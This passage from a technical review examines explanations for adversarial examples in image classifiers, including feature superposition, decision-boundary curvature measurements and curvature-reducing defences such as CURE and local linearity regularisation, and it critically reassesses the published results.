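Part of this trend may come from having fewer dimensions. An attack has to move the layer's state so that its dot product with w_b rises relative to its dot product with w_a. If the state moved in a random direction that did this, the average cosine between its movement and w_b − w_a would be 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. A narrow layer is therefore likely to show higher correlations even if the attack doesn't specifically exploit overlap. The correlation also describes an attack's pattern, not its size, so a high value doesn't mean the network is easy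 to fool.

Real networks may not need a narrow layer for their features to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The number of directions that held 95% of the variance in the layer they measured fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation can create adversarial vulnerability by accident. Here too, the correlation doesn't measure boundary distances.

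Overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the whole explanation. The last layer of a typical ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, which is too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to be perpendicular but more than enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 networks with standard training have robust accuracies near zero. If superposition is the main cause in those networks, it must be in earlier layers, where nobody knows the features in advance. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

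Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder suggestion that it may be the primary cause. They began with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the features, and dividing it by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. (The paper's formula appears to divide by 100, but then the result could hardly exceed 1, the value above which the paper infers superposition.)

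Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and measured how much a small attack increased the reconstruction error. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks paired features in opposite directions, as in the four-class example. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against the trend, since fewer active features leave fewer routes for an attack.

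They then tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, it halved the average overlap between features. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as the number. These toy networks reconstruct inputs instead of classifying them, so "vulnerable" here means a larger reconstruction error.

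For real images, Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Its reconstruction error should be larger when features overlap more. With the number of active features fixed, the error was lower for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than for an ordinary one. They say they know of no change other than reduced overlap that would lower the error. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training can make a network discard information it would otherwise use, and a layer that carries less information is easier to reconstruct, however its features are arranged.

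They also found that adversarial images activated more features. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The PGD result is consistent with an attack that works through many overlapping features, but it isn't specific evidence for superposition, because the autoencoder might need more features to describe any unusual activity if it learned from ordinary images. They could not test whether reducing superposition makes a large image network robust, because no one has yet found a way to change superposition directly in such a network.

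### Too few dimensions or too many features

Superposition and unnecessary features explain adversarial fragility in almost opposite ways. In the theory of Wang, Gao and Qi, a classifier is fragile because it uses a feature that the oracle ignores. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the oracle uses every input feature, since each is evidence for some class, and the network is fragile because it cannot represent them all separately. According to the earlier theory, a network that lacks some of the oracle's features and has no unnecessary ones should be inaccurate but robust. These networks are accurate but fragile. They are accurate because sparse inputs rarely expose what the compression has lost.

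The remedies differ too. If unnecessary features are the problem, a designer should remove them, and widening a layer could do harm by giving the network room for more. A wider layer should help if the problem is overlap, provided the network uses the extra dimensions to separate the features it already has. Both problems can also occur together. A network short of dimensions may store a useful feature, such as the shape of an ear, along a direction that overlaps with a background texture. An attacker can then change the texture to alter how strongly the network detects the ear, and deleting the shared direction would remove both features.

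## What measured decision boundaries look like

The explanations above imply different shapes for the boundary near an image. If adversarial examples lie in pockets, an attack should end in a small, isolated region of the wrong class. The curved model of universal perturbations predicts a boundary that bends sharply along a few directions and is nearly flat along the rest. If the cause is thousands of unused inputs or overlapping features, the boundary could be close to the image in many directions at once. Researchers have measured boundaries directly since 2017, but their results depend heavily on which points and directions they choose.

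### Islands or connected regions

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each class occupies a single connected region in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They took two images with the same predicted label and drew a straight line between them. If the line left the class, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then repeated the procedure on each half. They stopped when every point they sampled along the path had that label.

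They ran this search on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs that included an adversarial example made from a photograph of another class, and 1,000 pairs that included slightly altered random noise. It found a nearly straight path every time. The regions aren't convex, though. A random mixture of two images from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it.

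This is good evidence against isolated pockets, because the adversarial examples belonged to the same region as real members of the class. But a connected region can still be extremely thin in places. The paths could also pass through points with impossible pixel values, since the search didn't exclude them. And the result doesn't contradict the other half of Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion, that errors near an image are very unlikely to turn up by chance.

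### Mostly flat, and bending away from the image

Fawzi and colleagues also computed the principal curvatures of LeNet's and Network-in-Network's decision boundaries at the points nearest 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. On average, the large majority of these curvatures were close to zero. A few directions had clearly positive or negative curvature, and the overall profile was skewed toward negative values, where the boundary bends away from the image. Among the directions shared across images, those with the most curvature looked like small striped patches, similar to the edge detectors in the early stages of vision.

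Negative average curvature means that a typical sideways change must be larger to reach the boundary than it would if the boundary were flat. The curvature that brings other classes closer must therefore be confined to a minority of directions. This is consistent with the random-subspace experiments in *Robustness of classifiers*, where measured distances were slightly longer than the flat rule predicted. However, the distances could also have been longer because the attack missed the shortest change.

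Some of the negative bias may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest each image. If the boundary is bumpy, that point will often be the tip of a bump that sticks out toward the image, where the boundary curves away from the image on every side. The curvature at the nearest point also can't exceed 1/r, where r is the distance from the image to the boundary, but it has no limit in the negative direction. A boundary that bends equally in both directions overall could therefore look negatively curved from every image.

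### Using the bias to detect altered images

Fawzi and colleagues used this bias to detect adversarial examples. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, where the network predicts the rival class. The logit difference F is defined relative to the predicted class, so crossing the boundary reverses its sign and the sign of the curvature. The same part of the boundary that bulges toward the original image curves toward the altered image when viewed from the other side.

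For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% and 94% of original images and 96% and 93% of altered ones. (The paper's table prints the signs the other way round from its text and its algorithm, perhaps because it subtracts the two logits in the opposite order.)

Computing thousands of principal curvatures is too slow for ImageNet, so the detector averages the curvature along random directions. It also uses the gradient and Hessian at the image itself, so it doesn't need to search for the boundary. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. Choosing the class whose boundary curved most toward an altered image also recovered the image's original label in 92% of cases on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

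Detection became less accurate when the researchers multiplied the changes by 2 or 5, as expected from a method that relies on the shape of the boundary very close by. An attacker could therefore easily weaken the detector by making larger changes. The experiments extend the evidence for the asymmetry to three ImageNet networks, but they are weaker evidence for a practical defence.

### Counting adversarial directions on MNIST

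In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count the separate directions that lead to a nearby error, which curvature at one point doesn't measure. They looked for mutually perpendicular changes of limited length that each fooled the network.

Even a flat boundary allows many such changes. Suppose it is at distance r and changes can have length ε. A change at angle θ to the shortest one crosses the boundary if ε cos θ is greater than r. The squares of the cosines that perpendicular directions make with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so the number of successful directions is at most about

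(ε/r)²

With r = 1 and ε = 5, the maximum is 25. Tramèr and colleagues' method reaches the corresponding maximum for a linear approximation to the loss by giving every change the same angle to the gradient. Its count mostly measures how long the changes are allowed to be, and it can be high without any curvature.

With ε = 5, they found an average of 44.3 directions for a fully connected MNIST network, of which 24.9 also fooled a second network. For a convolutional network, the figures were 15.2 and 2.2. In the fully connected case, random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether the sampling allowed equal movement forward and backward along each direction. If it did, a single flat boundary couldn't produce these rates, because half of the changes would move away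 from it.

Other search methods found very different numbers of adversarial directions. One used a quadratic approximation to the loss to find the best direction, then looked for the best direction perpendicular to it. It found only one adversarial direction, in a network whose smooth activations made the Hessian usable. The Hessian's entries were small, the best change was almost parallel to the gradient, and the best perpendicular change caused no misclassifications. This is expected if the boundary is nearly flat, because a change perpendicular to the most direct path runs almost parallel to the boundary and gets little closer to it. A third method, which searched only within the region where the network is exactly linear, found an average of 2.6 directions.

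Another problem is that Tramèr and colleagues clipped each altered image, resetting any pixel below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are black, with value 0, so clipping removes any decrease to them and can change the direction. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two black pixels are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (1, 0), which is only 45° from the first. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) and found that no pair of directions remained perpendicular after clipping.

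They conclude that the reported subspaces are ill-defined. This is a fair objection to the count of 44 perpendicular directions. But the clipped images still fooled the networks, and vectors that aren't perpendicular can span many dimensions, so the objection doesn't show that the true number of dimensions is small.

Tramèr and colleagues also moved MNIST images along a line and recorded where different classifiers' boundaries lay, a measurement that doesn't depend on perpendicular directions. For two ordinary neural networks, the first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was only 0.32. When the second network had adversarial training, the gap rose to 0.63, which was still too small to stop a change of length 5 from transferring. Boundaries were farther away in random directions than toward another class, but there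 too, the gap between two classifiers' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance to either.

### Fifty directions for every CIFAR-10 image

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by building the pixel limits into the search. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that caused any error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and found all 50 directions for every image. They tested a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with and without adversarial training.

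This count is more informative than the earlier one because the search takes the shortest change first. If the boundary with each rival class were flat, an exact search could find at most nine directions on CIFAR-10, one for each rival. An inexact search can find more, because its first changes don't point straight at a boundary, so later changes can still use part of the direction that does. Still, 50 directions for every image would be surprising unless the boundaries bend around the image.

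The lengths also grew slowly. For each direction, the next table shows the share of images for which a change of a given l2 length could fool the classifier. The accuracies in the paper are percentages of a larger test set, so the table rescales them to shares of the images that Paiton and colleagues searched.

| Network | Length of change | 1st direction | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
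| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 2 | 97% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 98% | 81% | 51% | 15% | 5% |

A change of a given length that worked in the best direction usually also worked in the tenth best on CIFAR-10, but usually not on MNIST. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the 500 MNIST images, and the last two MNIST figures seem to cover only the images for which it found enough directions. The table shows a large difference between the two datasets, although Paiton and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent. They suggest MNIST is harder to search because its pixels are already close to their limits. That may be true, but the quadratic search by Tramèr and colleagues also found almost nothing after the first direction.

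Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions in each subspace. As they added dimensions, the distance to the boundary rose smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions. In some two-dimensional slices, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either, but these slices were less common.

These distances leave out every combination that reached the boundary only after some pixel had left its allowed range. This excluded up to 60% of the combinations in a subspace for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, and 90% in six-dimensional subspaces for the ordinary MNIST network. Some were excluded because the image already had fully black or white pixels, but others presumably because the boundary was far away, so the average for the rest is too short. There is strong evidence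 that the boundary is close along 50 perpendicular directions, but weaker evidence that it is close everywhere in the space they span.

The search stopped at 50, so that number isn't an estimate of any dimension. It is only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

For 50 of the CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points along the first ten directions. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Near the images, the ordinary network's boundary tended to have negative mean curvature, as Fawzi and colleagues had found with much smaller networks. The curvatures were more extreme in the subspaces the search had found than in random ones.

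The researchers also measured curvature at boundary points between two test images, without choosing points for being close to either image. The mean curvature there was smaller. This could be because choosing the nearest point exaggerates the curvature, but the boundary may really be straighter between natural images.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, especially near the images. It made much less difference within random subspaces. The training method affected curvature and distance far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The WideResNet showed a similar pattern, but that comparison used only ten images and eight directions per image because of the computation required.

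Scale may explain part of this flattening. Curvature has units of one over length, so enlarging a boundary eightfold around an image, without changing its shape, divides every curvature by eight. In the table, changes along the first direction must be eight times as long to fool the adversarially trained network on about the same share of images, and at that length the later directions also give similar results. A better comparison would multiply each curvature by the image's boundary distance r, because that product determines how much the bending shortens a sideways change relative to r. Paiton and colleagues report curvature and distance separately, so their results don't show how much the shape itself changed.

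They also found that adversarial training usually increased the variety of classes near an image. The errors in the first 50 directions were spread more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes in ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet. Several flat boundaries with different classes can surround an image as one curved boundary can, so adversarial training could replace part of what looks like curvature in an ordinary network with a set of flatter boundaries.

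All of these curvature figures come from networks with exponential linear units, which Paiton and colleagues used because the units' second derivative exists everywhere except at zero. Using them in place of the usual rectified linear units hardly changed accuracy. But the figures may not apply to networks of rectified linear units, which most other studies attack and whose decision boundaries bend only at creases. On MNIST, the curvatures were smaller overall, though the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved within the found subspaces than that of its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

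### Were the earlier curvature formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues claim that most earlier studies used incorrect formulas for boundary curvature, which would undermine much of the evidence for the local view. Their main test is a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, where every principal curvature should be 1/r.

They first tested a formula that Ben Poole and co-workers published in 2016, which is the same as the earlier formula for principal curvature, PHP/‖∇F‖, apart from its sign. For the sphere, F is the squared length of x, so the gradient has length 2r and the Hessian is twice the identity matrix. The formula therefore gives the correct curvature, 2/(2r) = 1/r, in each of the n − 1 tangent directions, and 0 along the normal, which is perpendicular to the surface.

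That zero isn't a principal curvature, because the normal isn't a direction along the surface. Paiton and colleagues still included it when they averaged the errors over all n values, and its error of 1/r makes the average error 1/(nr).

| Dimensions n | Radius r | Error reported | 1/(nr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
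| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The other four cases in the paper also match, so the formula is exact once one discards the extra zero. On CIFAR-10, keeping the zero would change the mean curvature by only one part in 3,072. An appendix to the same paper derives this expression for tangent directions as a step toward its own formula.

The objection is stronger for the second formula, which comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis. As Paiton and colleagues quote it, the projection is P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This removes the normal direction only if the gradient has length 1. On the sphere, it multiplies that direction by 1 − 4r² instead of zero, which leaves a false curvature of (1 − 4r²)²/r. At r = 10 this is about 15,900, though the values for the tangent directions are still correct. The errors in Paiton and colleagues' table are larger than this formula would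 produce, but they are also consistent with an error in a single direction, with 4nr² in place of 4r².

Fawzi and colleagues print the same projection. If they also left the gradient unnormalised in their code, the boundary's normal could have been counted among the most curved directions. The normal is the direction of the shortest adversarial change, so this would partly explain why adversarial changes overlapped so much with the directions of bending. They may well have normalised the gradient in the code, but the paper alone doesn't show whether they did. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases.

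The work on universal perturbations has a different problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include the length of the gradient in their theorem's condition, but they define the curvature in their experiments using PHP alone. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 would multiply this measure by 10 without moving the boundary. The sign of the measured curvature is still right, so the claim that the boundary bends toward most images within the shared subspace still holds. But the size can't be compared between networks, or with the curvature that the theorem requires. Images with steep scores were probably also given too much weight when the researchers averaged over images to find the subspace.

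Their strongest results don't rely on these magnitudes. Random vectors from the subspace succeed regardless of the units of curvature, and computing the slices along universal perturbations didn't require a Hessian.

One of the mixed second derivatives in Paiton and colleagues' own published formula has the wrong index, which makes a matrix asymmetric when it should be symmetric. The sphere test couldn't reveal this error, because all the mixed derivatives of a squared length are zero. The code may still be correct, since the researchers report that it passed other tests on known functions.

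### Choosing where to measure

Most of this evidence comes from boundary points that attacks found, which are unusual. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead draw random points from a chosen region, such as small cubes around the training images, and count how many lie within a short distance ε of the boundary. For a smooth boundary and small ε, the layer within ε of the boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's size.

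In convolutional networks, a smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy, but in fully connected networks the relationship varied between tasks. A large boundary could be one crumpled surface or several flat ones, so these results don't distinguish between the geometric explanations. Burfitt and colleagues also assume, following earlier work, that boundaries are flat in almost all directions. But the formula for the layer's volume has further terms that depend on curvature, and they suggest that these could eventually be estimated by measuring layers of several thicknesses. Those estimates would provide a check on the negative bias without starting from the nearest boundary point.

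The choice of directions matters as much as the choice of points. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) attacks images within random subspaces and notes that specially chosen subspaces would probably do better. The difference between random and chosen directions can be large. By the flat-boundary rule, the nearest error in a random 50-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10 is about 7.8r away. Yet for at least 43 of Paiton and colleagues' 100 images, the ordinary network's nearest error was more than 0.1 away and the tenth perpendicular direction reached an error within 0.25, which is less than 2.5 times as far.

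A boundary can therefore be flat along most directions and still be close to an image in dozens of them. The shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues found may be largely the same as the individual directions that Paiton and colleagues found, but nobody appears to have compared them. If most of an image's 50 directions lay within the 200 or so that images share, the nearby errors would have a common source in how the network responds to certain patterns. If most lay outside, each image would have its own vulnerable directions, and suppressing the shared ones would leave most of those unchanged.

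## Whether flattening the boundary makes a classifier robust

Adversarial training flattens a network's decision boundary and makes the network more robust, so it can't show whether the flattening causes the robustness. Pushing the boundary away from the images might also smooth it as a side effect. A more direct test is to train for flatness without adversarial examples and see whether robustness improves. Several groups have obtained robust networks this way, but their methods changed more than the curvature of the boundary.

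### Penalising changes in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced curvature regularisation, or CURE, which penalises the Hessian H of the loss ℓ with respect to the input. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. One can estimate Hz without computing H, from the gradients at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

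CURE uses a single direction z for each image, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, because the loss tends to curve sharply in that direction. Averaging over many random directions would be slow, and the loss is nearly flat along most of them. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The step h was 1.5 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this shifts each one by about 7/255, so the penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient near a fast-gradient-sign example. (The paper gives a scale of 0 to 255, on which the same step would be only 3% of one grey level.)

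The researchers fine-tuned trained networks this way for 20 passes through the data, then tested them against 20-step PGD attacks with shifts of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean: ResNet-18 | Clean: WideResNet | Attacked: ResNet-18 | Attacked: WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

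Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is "a driving effect" of adversarial training rather than a by-product. They suggest that CURE falls short of adversarial training because it leaves out effects beyond the second derivative, or because they chose its settings badly.

The gain from zero is impressive, but it is hard to attribute to lower boundary curvature because of the direction CURE penalizes. Boundary curvature describes bending along tangent directions, while CURE uses a direction z that lies roughly along the gradient, which is perpendicular to them. If z pointed exactly along the gradient and h were very small, the penalty would not include PHP, the part of the Hessian that describes the boundary's bending. The researchers report almost identical results with the exact gradient direction. Their estimate of the whole Hessian's size also fell during training,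 so the boundary probably became flatter, even though the penalty didn't directly target its curvature.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured flatness over the whole region that an attacker can reach. Their measure, γ, is the largest error that a linear approximation to the loss makes within that region:

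γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all changes δ within the norm bound

During training, local linearity regularisation (LLR) uses a few gradient steps to search for the δ with the largest error. It then penalises γ and |δ·∇ℓ(x)|, the change in the loss that the gradient predicts for the same δ.

The following results are for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, again with shifts of up to 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. The stronger attack targets each wrong class separately.

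| Training | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy and adversarial training reached 39.7%. LLR also trained in a fifth of the time. At 16/255, every method's accuracy was below 8%.

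Like adversarial training, LLR pushes down the loss on an altered copy of the image, ℓ(x + δ). It does this by minimising ℓ(x), the linear error and |δ·∇ℓ(x)|. By the definition of the linear error, ℓ(x + δ) can't exceed the sum of these three terms.

### Gradient masking

In the LLR table, adversarial training does best under the weaker attack and LLR does best under the stronger one. A sharply curved loss can cause such reversals by making a network look more robust than it is, which is a form of gradient masking. The gradient at the image then poorly predicts the loss a short distance away, so an attack that takes only a few steps can miss nearby errors. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested was 38.0% accurate under a one-step attack but 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of PGD, with shifts of up to 4/255 in both cases.

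Gradient masking can also make adversarial training fail. When Qin and colleagues trained with one or two attack steps, γ was on the order of 10, and robust accuracy under a strong attack was zero. With four or more steps, γ was on the order of 0.1, and robust accuracy was about 46%. Training against the weak attacks had made the loss jagged, which caused those attacks to fail without moving the errors away from the images.

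An extremely flat loss can hide errors too. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong classes. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other, that probability is around 10⁻⁴⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even if the boundary is close. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, demonstrates this with a network whose gradients had almost all vanished. Dividing its logits by a constant changed none of its answers but made PGD far more effective. Another network in the paper was 89.5% accurate under an attack on the usual loss but 0.0% under an attack on differences between logits.

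CURE and LLR kept most of their reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of their robustness was real. The AutoAttack paper tested 49 networks from published defences, and only LLR's had a robust accuracy at least as high as reported (52.84%, against a reported 52.81%). CURE's WideResNet fell from 41.4% to 38.5% and its ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.7%.

Adversarial training has since become much more effective than CURE. In 2026 experiments on activation functions by Yunrui Yu, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, a standard ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT, a newer adversarial training method, reached 51.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same attack size. That is almost 18 points above CURE's ResNet-18 and close to LLR's result, which came from a much larger network.

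### A penalty on curvature also reduces slopes

A linear classifier's boundary is completely flat, yet the fast gradient sign attack fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' linear digit classifier almost every time, so flatness is not sufficient for robustness. Linear classifiers also show how a curvature penalty can increase robustness without changing the boundary's curvature.

In the tilted classifier F = x₁ + x₂ tan t, the two classes, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are both cos t from the boundary. F is linear, but the loss log(1 + exp(−F)) is curved, and its largest second derivative at the first class is 0.197/cos²t. Reducing the tilt from about 84° to zero lowers this curvature from 19.7 to 0.197 and increases each class's distance from the boundary from 0.1 to 1. Penalising the loss's curvature would therefore reduce the tilt and make the classifier up to ten times as robust, even though its boundary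 is flat at every tilt.

The penalty works here by reducing the slope of F, because the curvature of the loss grows with the square of that slope. Qin and colleagues prove a similar relationship for networks. If p is the probability of the correct class, then

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p)

where e is the error from treating the logits as linear in a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.02 and negligible e, the gradient can't predict a change in the loss of more than 0.21. A penalty on γ alone therefore limits the gradient as well. In their experiments, this penalty alone gave a robust accuracy of 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% on ImageNet. Penalising the gradient term too raised these figures to 51.1% and 47.0%.

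A nearly linear loss can also help by making the search for adversarial examples during training more accurate, since two gradient steps are then enough to find a change close to the worst one. Qin and colleagues' two-step version of LLR, with no separate gradient term, reached a robust accuracy of 44.5%, while two-step adversarial training ended at 0%. Some of the benefit of a flatter loss may therefore come from better training examples rather than from the shape of the final boundary.

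Methods that limit curvature everywhere have a similar problem. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proposes penalising an upper bound on the whole network's curvature. The bound is easy to compute when every layer is 1-Lipschitz, but that condition also caps the network's slope.

### Lower curvature with steep gradients

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing curvature by itself in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They point out that a network with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian too, so a small Hessian doesn't show that the network is closer to linear. They instead use normalised curvature, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian divided by the length of the loss's gradient.

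Computing Hessians during training is slow, so they designed networks whose curvature is easy to limit. The activation function is a smoothed rectified linear unit,

(1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2)

where β is learned separately for each layer. It approaches a rectified linear unit as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero. Convolutional and fully connected layers can't stretch their inputs, and the normalisation layers have an adjustable limit on stretching. The training penalty lowers β and this limit.

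The researchers tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using PGD with l2 changes of length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Average loss gradient | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
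| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network's normalised curvature was about a quarter of the ordinary network's and its gradients were slightly steeper, but its accuracy under attack was only about two percentage points higher. The gradient penalty reduced curvature less, but it halved the gradient and raised accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Results were similar under a stronger attack, with accuracies of 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.7% for the low-curvature network and 50.3% for the network trained with the gradient penalty.

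CURE and the gradient penalty produced the same average gradient and nearly the same accuracy at both lengths, so CURE seems to have worked mainly by shrinking gradients on this dataset. Curvature may still matter once gradients are small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at length 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2, and one would expect a larger gain at the longer length if curvature were responsible.

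Normalised curvature still isn't the curvature of the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, it equals p‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the list of weights. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10 raises normalised curvature at least tenfold for correctly classified inputs, although the boundary stays flat and doesn't move. This may explain why the gradient penalty lowered normalised curvature, a result that surprised Srinivas and colleagues. The logits of a linear classifier have zero normalised curvature, so this example also contradicts a claim in their appendix that the loss's normalised curvature is always less than that of the logits.

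The averages in the table also mix a network's slopes with its confidence. The loss gradient is small wherever the network is confident, so two networks with the same average loss gradient can have different slopes in F and different score gaps. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that curvature is the main cause of fragility in these networks. The paper calls low curvature "necessary" for robustness, but its theorem shows only that low curvature and a small gradient together are sufficient to limit how much the loss can change.

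### Curvature in the activation function

Varying a network's activation function can also change its curvature without altering the training method. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that smoother activations largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as adversarial training continues.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that too little curvature in a network's activation functions can reduce its robustness. They varied the largest second derivative of three families of smooth activation functions, including versions of softplus and Swish, in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, rose until the largest second derivative was about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. The pattern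 held across three adversarial training methods, two network sizes, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best activation reached 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for rectified linear units. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain. The overall rise and fall is more believable because it spans many neighbouring settings.

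They argue that activations with too little curvature limit what a network can compute. That can't be quite right, because a network can compensate by rescaling its weights. For example, multiplying the weights into a softplus unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 has the same effect as making its largest second derivative ten times as large. All curvature settings within a family of activations therefore allow essentially the same functions, so the best range of curvature must depend on the scale of the weights that training starts from and favours.

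Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to a sharper loss, but they measured how the loss curves as the weights change, not as the image changes, and did so on networks trained without adversarial examples. The two kinds of curvature may be connected, since *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a paper on identifying the pixels behind a prediction, derives a link between them. But without measurements of input curvature, the activation results don't show that robust accuracy peaked where the decision boundary was flattest.

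### An experiment that would separate the causes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that more curvature allows a shorter adversarial change when the gradient and the gap to the misclassification threshold are held fixed. Their training experiment held neither fixed. A proper test would hold both fixed while varying the curvature of the boundary, and would use the logit difference F instead of the loss.

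Varying the curvature in the earlier two-dimensional example gives the expected result. Let F = 1 − a − ½kb², where a is again the distance moved toward the boundary and b is the distance moved sideways. At the input, F and the length of its gradient are both 1 for every k, so changing k changes only the curvature there.

| Curvature k | Boundary distance r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
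| 4 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.35 |

For comparison, doubling the gradient when k is zero reduces r to 0.5.

To run this test on a network, researchers could add penalties that hold F and the length of its gradient at chosen values for each training image and each nearby rival class. They would then train several groups of networks, each with a different target for the maximum curvature in directions perpendicular to the gradient. They would also have to keep F's second derivative along the gradient fixed, because otherwise F could become steeper on the way to the boundary. A comparison group would keep curvature fixed and vary the gradient.

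Training should not use adversarial examples, since a flatter loss would make them more effective. Each setting would need several runs, strong attacks to estimate r, and a check that the fixed quantities also stayed fixed on test images. If r rose as curvature fell, by roughly the amount the quadratic model predicts, curvature would be a cause of fragility. If r changed only in the comparison group, curvature would accompany fragility without causing it.

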